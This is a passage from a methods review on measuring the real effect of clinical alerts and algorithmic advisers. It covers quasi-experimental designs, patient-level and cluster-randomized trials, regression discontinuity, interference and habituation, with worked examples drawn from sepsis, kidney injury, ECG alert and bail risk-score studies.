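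Sepsis alerts raise the same difficulty, since clinicians who look harder for sepsis find milder cases. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews an evaluation of COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego. The evaluators compared 705 days before deployment with 145 days after it and found that mortality among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower after deployment, a relative fall of 17%. The data ended in April 2023, so the later period covers roughly one winter, while the earlier one covers almost two years of the pandemic. It is useful to compare how common sepsis was in each period as well as how many patients died, as *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* does for Epic's own sepsis model, because a jump in diagnoses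 would be a sign that the two groups of sepsis patients are not alike.

A finding of no effect is equally open to doubt. Amusa and colleagues also describe two Duke hospitals that introduced alerts based on NEWS. Evaluators compared 42,402 patients before the change with 42,920 after it and found no clear difference in intensive-care transfers or deaths. Nurses ignored 86% of the 175,357 alerts, so the alerts may well have had no effect. But if patients in the later period were sicker, that could have hidden a benefit.

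An interrupted time series improves on the simple comparison by using many measurements on each side of the change. The analyst fits

deaths in period t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (periods since deployment) + error

where "after" is 1 once the alert is live and 0 before. The coefficient b is the trend already under way, c is the sudden change at deployment and d is any change in the trend afterwards. If deaths per 10,000 patients in the invented hospital had been 350, 330, 310 and 290 in successive years, and were 190 in the first year with the alert, a before-and-after comparison would give 100 lives saved. The earlier trend predicts 270 deaths for that year, so the time series gives 80.

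This design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else began when the alert did. Hospitals that do not yet have the alert can help check the second assumption, because a fall in their deaths at the same time suggests another cause. The rollout at RWJBarnabas could have allowed such a check, since its index went live at the flagship hospital in May 2023, at three more hospitals later that year and at the rest in March 2024. However, managers chose that order, and the hospitals that went first may have been improving for other reasons. Randomizing the order would remove that doubt.

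### Prompt and slow responses to an alert

Other evaluations look only at the period after deployment and compare patients by how their clinicians responded to the system. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, includes one such study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis alert. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had identified before anyone started antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for patients' presentation and severity of illness, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

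That shows the effect of a prompt response only if promptly and slowly confirmed cases otherwise differed only in ways the researchers adjusted for. There are good reasons to doubt this. A doctor who sees fever, low blood pressure and an infected wound confirms the alert at once. A patient whose sepsis is masked by another illness waits longer, and is harder to treat for the same reason. Better staffing on some wards can also confound the comparison, as can clinicians responding faster to patients who already worry them.

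An alert with no effect can look valuable in this design. In deployment C, 200 of the 1,000 flagged patients die whatever clinicians do. If clinicians promptly confirm 500 clear cases with a 15% risk of death and respond slowly to 500 puzzling ones with a 25% risk, 75 patients die in the prompt group and 125 in the slow group. Mortality is 10 percentage points lower in the prompt group only because its patients were at lower risk to begin with.

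Even if every confounder had been recorded, the TREWS comparison could not settle whether to install the system, because all 6,877 patients had the alert switched on. Without it, clinicians would have recognized many of these cases themselves, some of them quickly. The analysis also leaves out patients who had an alert but no sepsis, so it misses any harm from treating false alarms.

Both non-randomized sepsis studies in the review reported lower mortality, while the randomized ones reported mainly faster antibiotics. In one randomized study of 598 emergency patients, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Bias could explain the difference in findings, but so could sample size, since a few hundred patients are too few to detect a plausible change in deaths.

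### Emulating a trial with existing records

Target trial emulation is a more disciplined way to use the same kind of records. The analyst first writes the protocol of the randomized trial that would answer the question, including who is eligible, which strategies it compares, when follow-up starts and which outcome counts. Then the analyst imitates each part with patients already on record. Random assignment is the one part that the records cannot supply, and adjustment has to replace it. If L stands for a patient's recorded characteristics and Z is 1 for patients whose clinicians had the adviser, the estimate is

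Σ over L of { E[Y | Z = 1, L] − E[Y | Z = 0, L] } × P(L)

The analyst compares patients who had access to the adviser with patients of the same type (the same L) who did not, then averages over all types. This gives the causal effect if, within each type, access was unrelated to how patients would have fared with or without the adviser. Every type of patient must also have had some chance of being in either group, a condition called positivity.

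Writing the protocol first also prevents mistakes unrelated to confounding, such as grouping patients by what happens after the clock starts. If the prompt group consists of patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, a patient who dies after one hour, before confirmation, is counted in the slow group, while everyone in the prompt group must have survived until confirmation. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. It should be small over three hours but could be large over three days. A real trial avoids it by assigning patients to groups when the alert fires.

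With an AI adviser, defining the strategies is harder than it is for a drug. Yang and colleagues address this step and sort records into three situations according to what they can reveal:

- If the hospital has never used the model, an analyst can reconstruct what it would have recommended for each past patient. The records contain nothing about how clinicians would have responded.
- If the model is live and the hospital logs when clinicians consult it, an analyst can separate decisions made with the model from decisions made without it. A log showing only that a recommendation appeared on screen does not settle whether the clinician considered it.
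- If the model is live and nobody logs its use, the records mix the two kinds of decision together, with nothing to tell them apart.

The overall rate at which clinicians follow recommendations is not enough to describe a strategy. Yang and colleagues imagine two equal groups of patients, all with a recommendation for treatment. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. If clinicians follow 90% of recommendations in the group that benefits and 50% in the other, average risk falls by 9 percentage points. If those rates are reversed, it falls by only 5 points, although clinicians follow 70% of recommendations overall in both cases.

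Yang and colleagues offer no estimator, and they state that their scheme does not establish whether the data can identify an effect. For the invented hospital, the sensible emulation would compare access with no access, for example by matching patients from wards with the alert to similar patients from wards without it. The analyst would need to know why some wards had the alert, and to find those reasons in the records.

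### Patients on either side of the threshold

In the designs so far, people or the calendar decided which patients the adviser reached. An alert threshold is a written rule, and regression discontinuity makes use of that. If an alert goes off at a score of 65, patients who score 64.9 and 65.1 are almost identical, but only one of them triggers it. Let S be the score and c the threshold. Then

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c] = (average outcome just above c) − (average outcome just below c)

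The analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold, using only patients within a chosen distance of it, and measures the gap between the two lines at the threshold. The key assumption is that, without the alert, outcomes would change smoothly across the threshold. Staff must not be able to shift a patient's score to one side of the threshold, and no other rule may take effect at the same score.

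*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the Epic index at Stanford Hospital. A score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who then met to work through a checklist. Of 9,938 patients on four medical units, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold. Crossing the threshold lowered the chance of an escalation (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The same analysis found no significant difference among patients whose scores the hospital had calculated without sending alerts, as expected if the alert caused the reduction.

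Two features of the study weaken this result. First, it used each patient's highest score of the stay, which the alert could lower. A patient on course for 80 who improved after the alert might peak at 66, which would put a sicker patient just above the line and make the alert look less useful. Second, it counted rapid response calls as a harm, although they were the purpose of the alert at RWJBarnabas. A bedside meeting might replace a call without changing how the patient fares. The study estimated that deaths fell by 0.4 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, too wide to confirm or contradict the 4.5-point fall in New Jersey.

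Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues, in *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury*, had far more data. Laboratories across Wales issue an alert when creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rises by 50% over the patient's usual level. This is a fixed rule rather than a learned model, but the design works the same way because measurement error alone can put a patient at 49% or 51%. In seven of the eight Welsh health boards, the alert was a line of text under the result. In the eighth, the laboratory also telephoned the clinical team, who had to complete a set of recommended care steps.

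Some patients below 50% still received an alert, because a second rule covers rapid rises. Xie and colleagues therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design:

effect of an alert = (jump in deaths at the threshold) / (jump in the share of patients with an alert)

If the death rate jumped by 1 percentage point at the alert threshold and the share of patients with an alert jumped by 50 points, the estimated effect of an alert would be a 2-point increase in the death rate. This estimate applies to patients whose alert depended on crossing the threshold.

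Across 861,494 hospital encounters, alerts raised deaths within a year by an estimated 1.31 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 3.07 to a rise of 4.74. Just below the threshold, 29.8% of patients died within a year, so the data roughly rule out a reduction of more than a tenth of that rate. They do not rule out a smaller reduction, so the conclusion that alerts "exerted no effects on survival" is stronger than the interval supports. As expected, age, kidney function and deprivation did not jump at the threshold, and there was no effect on new cancer diagnoses or on outcomes in the years before the alerts existed.

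In the same study, telephone calls raised the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis of kidney injury by 12.7 percentage points and the share with a repeat blood test by 9.8 points, but kidney outcomes did not improve. This suggests that the alerts failed at some step after diagnosis and retesting.

Earlier before-and-after studies of kidney alerts reported fewer deaths, but two randomized trials in American hospitals, one of them at Yale, did not. The Welsh result is consistent with the trials. Xie and colleagues suggest an effect similar to the Will Rogers phenomenon, in which doctors detect more cases as testing increases over time, so the average case becomes less serious.

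The main limit of regression discontinuity is that it estimates the alert's effect only for patients near the threshold. In deployment A, flagged patients have an average risk of 20% and the alert halves it, saving 10 lives per 100 patients. Patients at the threshold might have a risk of 8%, so halving it would save 4 per 100. Applying that figure to all 1,000 flagged patients would give an estimate of 40 lives saved instead of 100. In another hospital, the sickest patients might be beyond help, and the threshold estimate would be too high for flagged patients as a whole.

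The design can also make harm look like benefit. Suppose the alert doesn't change flagged patients' risk of death, but staff who hurry to them neglect the patients just below the threshold, whose risk rises from 8% to 10%. The gap at the threshold would then look like a benefit of 2 percentage points, although the alert's only effect was to increase deaths among unflagged patients.

### When the threshold or the model keeps changing

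Ordinary regression discontinuity needs a stable rule, but hospitals rarely keep their rules fixed. RWJBarnabas, for example, adjusted its overly sensitive alerts before its pilot began. When a hospital uses earlier patients' results to set a new threshold or retrain a model, a later patient's distance from the threshold depends on those results, so a score two points above the threshold in September does not mean the same as it did in March.

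Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact*, handle this by calculating the scores each patient would have had under the other versions of the model and threshold, which they call counterfactual risks. A patient with a 20% risk would trigger an alert under a threshold of 15% but not under one of 25%. Patients with matching sets of scores are comparable, even when the hospital treated them differently because they arrived under different versions. They model the outcome as a function of the whole set of scores, separately for treated and untreated patients, and then average the difference at the score of interest.

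They tested the method on a simulated programme that refers people at high risk of heart disease to preventive care. The risk threshold for referral started at 10% and was adjusted after every 100 patients so that the programme would refer about 30% of patients. It settled near 18%. At the final threshold, the method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, with an interval from 19.3 to 28.8. The true increase was 24.7 points.

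To use the method, a hospital would have to archive every version of its model and threshold. Every patient above the threshold would also have to receive the intervention, as in the simulation. A more worrying assumption is that patients who arrive at different times come from the same population, so that their expected outcomes with treatment, and their expected outcomes without it, stay the same over time. Comparing versions partly means comparing time periods, so a winter virus like the one in the previous section could distort the results. So far the evidence for the method comes from simulations.

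### Which estimates a hospital can use

| Design | Patients the answer covers | Conditions for a credible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Everyone admitted after deployment | Nothing else changed, and the alert did not alter who was counted |
| Interrupted time series | Everyone admitted after deployment | Steady earlier trend, no other change at the same date |
| Prompt against slow response | Patients who had an alert | The records contain every reason for a prompt response |
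| Target trial emulation | Patients who could have been in either group | The records contain every reason for access to the adviser |
| Regression discontinuity | Patients near the threshold | A strict rule, with nothing else tied to the same score |

Regression discontinuity deserves the most trust, because the hospital knows exactly why one patient triggered an alert and another did not, and can test for signs that the assumption has failed. But it needs many patients. Stanford's interval for deaths was 12 points wide and the Welsh one almost 8, whereas the invented alert saves 4 lives per 100 patients at the threshold, so one hospital would probably have to pool its data with others. The design cannot be used for an adviser that shows a score without an alert. It is weaker when clinicians can see the score as well as the alert, since a patient at 64 may then get much the same attention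 as one at 65.

An interrupted time series with comparison hospitals is suited to testing whether deaths fell overall if the effect is large and sudden. An effect that builds slowly as staff learn to use the alert is hard to distinguish from a background trend. Target trial emulation is reasonable when access depended on something the hospital recorded, such as the date a ward received new computers. Comparing prompt with slow responders deserves the least weight, because it requires data on clinicians' reasons for acting, which hospital records seldom capture.

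The hypothetical hospital's decision depends mostly on patients well above the threshold, who account for most of the preventable deaths. Regression discontinuity does not estimate the effect of flags on these patients, and the other designs can do so only by assuming that a trend holds or that the records are complete. To avoid both assumptions, the hospital would have to randomize which of these patients' flags clinicians see.

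## Randomizing patient by patient

In the simplest trial, the model scores every patient and a random draw determines whether clinicians see the result. If they do, the flag appears in the record as it would in ordinary use. Otherwise, the software logs the flag without displaying it, as in a silent trial. Each patient keeps the same assignment, so every clinician who opens that record sees the same thing.

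### What the hidden scores add

Suppose the invented hospital randomizes its 10,000 admissions this way, and clinicians respond to visible flags as in deployment A, halving deaths among the patients whose flags they see.

| | Flags hidden | Flags shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths among 500 flagged patients | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths among 4,500 other patients | 45 | 45 |
| All deaths | 145 | 95 |
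| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% |

The difference in total deaths, 50 per 5,000 patients or one percentage point, estimates the effect of the alert. In the same study, the accuracy figures for hidden flags show how well the model identifies patients who would die under usual care. The accuracy figures for visible flags are the same distorted ones as in deployment A.

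Both groups are in the hospital during the same months, so the trial doesn't rely on last year's death rate. If a winter virus doubles flagged patients' risk, about 40% of those with hidden flags will die, compared with about 20% of those with visible flags. The hospital can then see both the virus's effect and the benefit of showing the flags, which cancelled each other out when it had only accuracy figures.

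### How many patients the hospital needs

For two equal groups, the standard approximation is

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the death rate without the alert and p₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much individual outcomes vary by chance.

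In the invented hospital p₀ is 2.9% and p₁ is 1.9%, so the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0468 / 0.0001, or about 3,670 patients per group. That is 7,340 in all, roughly nine months of admissions.

The required number of patients rises steeply as the effect shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference in death rates. If clinicians acted on only half the flags and the death rate fell to 2.4%, the hospital would need about 16,200 patients per group. If the alert prevented one death in ten, it would need about 50,000 per group, which would take ten years of admissions.

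The hospital would need fewer patients if it randomized only those the model flags. Their death rate would fall from 20% to 10%, for which the formula gives 196 patients per group. The hospital could find those 392 flagged patients among about 3,900 admissions, because patients whose care the flag doesn't change would no longer dilute the effect. But this design has no comparison group for unflagged patients. If the screen also displays reassuring low scores, clinicians may pay less attention to patients who need it, and only a trial that randomizes everyone can detect that.

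### The Yale kidney alerts

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, ran a trial of this kind in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. A fixed rule, rather than a learned model, triggered the alert when a patient's creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times its lowest value of the past week. When a clinician opened such a patient's record, the software enrolled and randomized the patient. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up offered to add the diagnosis to the record and linked to a set of low-risk tests. For the others, the software logged a silent alert.

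Wilson and colleagues randomized patients because a hospital patient has many clinicians, and they change during the stay. The typical patient's alerts, including silent ones, went to seven clinicians. The ethics boards waived consent, partly because telling control patients about their diagnosis would itself have acted as an alert.

The main outcome was worsening of the kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. Wilson and colleagues had planned for a fall in this outcome from 24.5% to 19.6%. They enrolled 6,030 patients between March 2018 and December 2019 and found no benefit. The outcome occurred in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group. The interval for the relative risk (the rate with the alert divided by the rate without it) ran from 0.93 to 1.13, so a reduction of the size they had planned for is very unlikely.

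Clinicians had noticed the alerts. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the other group, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%, respectively. They called in kidney specialists equally often in both groups.

Results differed between hospitals, most strikingly for deaths.

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
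|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

### Did the alert kill patients in two hospitals?

Several facts suggest the harm was real. The software randomized patients within each hospital, so the comparison in the two smaller hospitals is also randomized. If the alert had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The death rate with usual care, 8.6%, matched the rate in the same hospitals two years before the trial, so the control group's death rate was not unusually low.

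Other facts suggest that the excess deaths were due to chance. Wilson and colleagues planned to examine each hospital separately, but they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. A test of whether the effect on deaths varied across the six hospitals, which doesn't depend on that grouping, gave a borderline P value of 0.05. Adjusting for patients' condition at the start reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58, so part of the excess probably arose because the alert group was sicker. The researchers also checked possible mechanisms, including extra fluids, drugs and the burden of other alerts, and none explained the deaths.

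Compared with the usual-care rates, the alert group had about 27 extra deaths in the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 fewer in the teaching hospitals. Few people would conclude from this trial that creatinine alerts saved 27 lives. The statistical evidence for the reduction is weaker than for the increase, but both figures come from the same subgroup split of a trial with no overall difference in deaths.

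Wilson and colleagues call the harm finding hypothesis-generating, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The alert may still cause harm, though probably less than the raw figures suggest, because people notice subgroups when chance has exaggerated their results. A small hospital can decide against this alert without settling whether it causes harm, since the trial showed no benefit that would justify the risk.

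A second trial could have tested the finding. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, studied a more specific pop-up, which named drugs that might be affecting the patient's kidneys and linked to the order screen. The drugs were anti-inflammatory painkillers, a group of blood-pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The protocol included the two non-teaching hospitals, with a separate interim check for harm, but the ethics board refused to extend the trial to them, so all 5,060 patients came from the four teaching hospitals.

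Clinicians stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of the alert group and 55.9% of the usual-care group. Worsening injury, dialysis or death occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual-care group. The relative risk was 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.01, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

Patients on proton pump inhibitors did better with the alert (27% against 31%). The original plan included this subgroup, which makes the result more credible than the one based on teaching status. But clinicians stopped the drug for only 22% of these patients with the alert, against 17% without it, and Wilson and colleagues estimated that stopping the drug accounted for about a tenth of the benefit. The rest may come from other changes in care or from chance.

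Trials elsewhere fit this pattern. The first randomized trial of such alerts, at the University of Pennsylvania, compared groups of 1,201 and 1,192 patients and found no difference in outcomes, according to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a bundle of recommended care in a trial of 2,208 adults in Nanjing. The combination changed care but did not improve outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found less worsening of kidney injury with alerts but no reduction in mortality.

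### An ECG alert that reduced deaths

An alert based on a learned model did better in Taiwan (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*). The model uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of death. It flagged patients who scored above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. These were about a tenth of the hospital patients. The doctor then received a text message asking for intensive attention to the patient.

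The trial randomized its 15,965 patients, not its 39 physicians, so each physician treated patients from both groups. Lin, Lin and Liu call the trial "patient-level" in *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial registration also describes patients as the randomized units.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of the 8,001 patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the 7,964 in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the difference came from the flagged patients, of whom 16.0% died with the alert and 23.0% without it.

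Because the model also scored control patients, Lin and colleagues could check its predictions under usual care. Flagged patients in the control group were far more likely to die than unflagged ones. Based on the published percentages, the flag's predictive value was 23% in the control group and 16% in the alert group, and its sensitivity was about 46% and 39% respectively, the same kind of fall as in deployment A.

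This is the strongest result among the trials in this section, with some reservations. The upper end of the interval is barely below 1. Deaths from heart disease among flagged patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but that is only about 16 deaths against one or two. This difference accounts for about a third of the deaths averted among flagged patients, so most of the benefit would have to come from preventing deaths from other causes. Several of the researchers may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the software.

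Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved, raises a different doubt in Merschel (2023), *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* He suggests that patients may have benefited because doctors spent more time with them and did more tests, whatever the AI had predicted. This matters little to a hospital deciding whether to switch on the alert, since the extra attention is part of what the alert does, but it does matter if the hospital wants to know whether it needs this model or could get the same result by asking doctors to look again at any patient with a simple warning sign. Testing that would take a third group, with alerts from a simpler score.

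An ECG alert for a weakly pumping heart had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomized trial among hospital inpatients in which 4.3% of the alert group and 4.5% of the control group died. Doctors ordered echocardiograms for about 17% of patients in both groups, so the alert did not change the step through which it was most likely to help.

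### A judge with and without a risk score

Courts have used the same design, with defendants in place of patients. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they call the first field experiment of this kind. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge this information for a randomly selected set of cases.

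In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the experiment to find out whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the score. A mistake means either releasing someone who then misbehaves or demanding bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind, because we never see what a person on bail would have done without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

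Random assignment gets around it. Suppose 1,000 defendants are in each group, with these results:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, behaves | 600 | 610 |
| Released, misbehaves | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Because chance formed the groups, the number who would behave if released is the same in both, apart from random variation. Call it N. The judge needlessly demanded bail from N − 600 people without the score and N − 610 with it. N is unknown, but it cancels out, so the score prevented 10 needless bail decisions. It also prevented 10 mistaken releases, for a total of 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases. In general,

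change in needless bail = −(change in defendants released who behave)

The same reasoning applies to the ECG reader for structural heart disease, where doctors confirm the disease only in patients they send for an echocardiogram. If doctors with the reader find 12 more cases per 1,000 patients than doctors without it, they also miss 12 fewer, even though nobody knows how many cases either group misses in total.

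In the experiment, showing the judge the score did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes. The judge went against the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and 24.5% after seeing it, so the score had some influence. But the judge demanded cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases in both groups.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the tool would have performed without the judge. The tool alone decided no cases in the experiment, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. This range is narrow when the judge and the tool mostly agree, because outcomes are unknown only where they disagree. The range was enough to show that the tool alone would have demanded needless bail more often than the judge did.

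These results depend on two assumptions. First, the score must affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell them about it. Second, a "correct" decision depends only on how the person would behave if released without bail, which ignores whether bail would have prevented the misconduct. Imai and colleagues account for this by separating people whom bail would restrain from those who would misbehave anyway, but that requires stronger assumptions.

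Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research on risk assessment tools in criminal justice and concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

### When one patient's alert affects another

In all these trials, the same people decided cases in both groups. The basic comparison assumes that a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own random assignment. But a doctor who sees flags for some patients may also treat the others differently, a problem statisticians call interference.

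Let Y(z, s) be a patient's outcome, where z is 1 if the patient's own flag is visible and s is the share of the doctor's patients with visible flags. A trial that shows half the flags estimates

E[Y(1, ½)] − E[Y(0, ½)]

The hospital wants to compare full adoption with no alert at all:

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)]

These invented death rates among flagged patients show how the two can differ. Without any alert, the rate is 20%.

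| Clinicians' reaction | Trial: flag hidden | Trial: flag shown | Trial's estimate | Full adoption | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from the flags to spot such patients | 15% | 10% | 5 points | 10% | 10 points |
| Tire as flags become more frequent | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 14% | 6 points |
| Take time from patients without a flag | 22% | 10% | 12 points | 12% | 8 points |

Learning makes the alert look less useful than it is. In the other two cases the trial makes it look better.

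How much doctors can learn depends on the alert. The kidney rule is so simple that any doctor can apply it without the pop-up, whereas the ECG model uses patterns that doctors usually miss. Attention is a bigger worry in the ECG trial, because doctors may have taken time from control patients. But the 39 doctors averaged only about 18 patients each with a visible alert, so the control patients probably lost little. Full adoption would roughly double the number of patients with visible alerts per doctor.

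Researchers often respond to learning by enrolling more patients, as Wilson and colleagues did when they enlarged their first trial by 20%. A larger sample restores some of the power but does not correct the estimate. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about contamination, in which one group's treatment reaches the other. Suppose one in eight control patients in the invented hospital in effect received the benefit of the alert. The trial would need about 4,700 patients per group instead of 3,670 for the same power, and it would still estimate a benefit of 0.875 percentage points instead of 1.

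*A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that a contamination rate of one in eight was typical in trials of complex treatments in mental health, where a main cause was clinicians treating patients in both groups. The review found little evidence that trials randomizing groups of patients reported different effects from trials randomizing individuals. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends randomizing individuals wherever possible, because randomizing groups requires more patients and introduces its own biases.

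The kidney and court researchers looked for interference and found none, but their tests were weak. In the second kidney trial, the alert's effect did not shrink significantly over time or as doctors saw more alerts. Such tests can miss modest changes, and they can't detect a shift in attention that begins on the first day. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to make interference less likely. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases influenced later decisions and found no sign of it, but noted that the test might lack power.

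### Effects that change with use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 examined whether its effect changed with use. They propose that trials estimate four quantities. Suppose that, after several months, doctors decide correctly for 70% of patients if they have never had the adviser, 80% if they are using it for the first time, 74% if they have used it throughout, and 66% if they have used it throughout and then lose it.

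- The immediate effect is 80 − 70 = +10 points.
- The habituation effect, the change that comes from repeated use, is 74 − 80 = −6 points.
- The global effect is 74 − 70 = +4 points, the sum of the first two.
- The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4 points, which means that doctors have lost some of their own ability.

A hospital that knew only the global effect might accept a 4-point gain without trying to improve it. The separate figures suggest that doctors have begun to ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and that more training might recover some of the lost benefit.

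Wang and Baiocchi also calculate how far a patient-by-patient trial can miss the global effect. In one of their models, doctors agree with the adviser more often the more they have used it. Let β be the increase in agreement that comes from constant use compared with first use, μ the share of recommendations that are correct, and p the share of patients with visible advice. Each extra agreement with a correct recommendation adds a right decision, and each extra agreement with a wrong one removes a right decision. The gain from habit is therefore (2μ − 1)β. Doctors in the trial use the adviser for only a share p of their patients, so they develop only that share of the habit. In a long trial the error is

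trial's estimate − global effect = −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

If the adviser is right 80% of the time, β is 20 points, and half the patients have visible advice, then the trial underestimates the gain in correct decisions by 6 points. The trial overestimates the benefit in a second model, where doctors lose trust after each wrong recommendation, and underestimates it in a third, where they learn when to trust the adviser. These models are deliberately simple, and the first assumes that doctors are no better at rejecting bad advice than good advice, which is probably too pessimistic. In all three models, the error shrinks as p approaches 1.

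Their alternative, the stepped double wedge, randomizes clinicians. Some always have the adviser, some never do, some start using it at a random point, and some stop using it at a random point. Comparing these groups gives all four effects without the bias, but the estimates are less precise. In simulations of the first model, the new design needed about 3,700 clinicians to have a smaller overall error than a patient-by-patient trial when β was 5 points, and about 175 when β was 20 points. Wang and Baiocchi suggest it when a trial has many clinicians and there is some reason, such as a pilot study, to expect behaviour to change. They add that the trial may have to randomize whole sites if clinicians compete for intensive-care beds or influence each other's opinion of the adviser.

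With a patient-by-patient trial, the invented hospital could look for learning by comparing flagged patients in its control group with those in the silent trial, 20% of whom died. If only 15% of flagged control patients die, doctors may have learned from the flags they saw, or nursing may have improved. Wilson and colleagues planned a similar comparison for their second trial, but the pandemic spoiled it. The combined outcome occurred in 16.8% of comparable patients before the trial and in about a quarter of the control group during it. To separate learning from other changes, the hospital would need clinicians who see no flags during the same months, which means randomizing clinicians.

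## Randomizing clinicians, wards or hospitals

A cluster-randomized trial assigns patients in groups, such as everyone whom one doctor treats or everyone on one ward. In the notation of the last section, a clinician with the adviser has it for all patients (s = 1) and a clinician without it has it for none (s = 0), so the trial estimates

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)]

Randomizing clinicians, wards or hospitals measures the effect of full adoption, provided that the two groups of clinicians do not influence each other. However, it requires many more patients than randomizing patients individually.

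### Why researchers assign advice by cluster

Advice about one patient can change how a clinician treats the next. Korom and colleagues saw this in their 2025 study of AI Consult, where the language model also reviewed the notes of clinicians without the tool and logged its output without showing it to them. The share of visits in which the model's first review produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. If they had also treated the control patients, the study would have understated the tool's effect.

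Other decision-support tools are meant for a whole team. CONCERN, an early-warning score for hospital patients, appears on the patient list that a unit's nurses and doctors see when they log in. Its designers want the team to share one view of who is at risk. Hospitals also train staff and appoint local champions ward by ward.

Hemming and Taljaard's *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* accepts that there are reasons to randomize clusters, but advises researchers to randomize the smallest unit that will work, so wards are better than hospitals when either would work.

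### Intracluster correlation and the design effect

Patients on the same ward share staff and equipment and often have similar illnesses, so their outcomes tend to be alike. Adding another patient from a ward already well represented in the trial therefore provides less information than adding one from a new ward.

Write a patient's outcome as

Y = overall average + u + e

where u is the ward's departure from the average, shared by all its patients, and e is the patient's own departure. If u has variance B and e has variance W, the intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between wards:

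ρ = B / (B + W)

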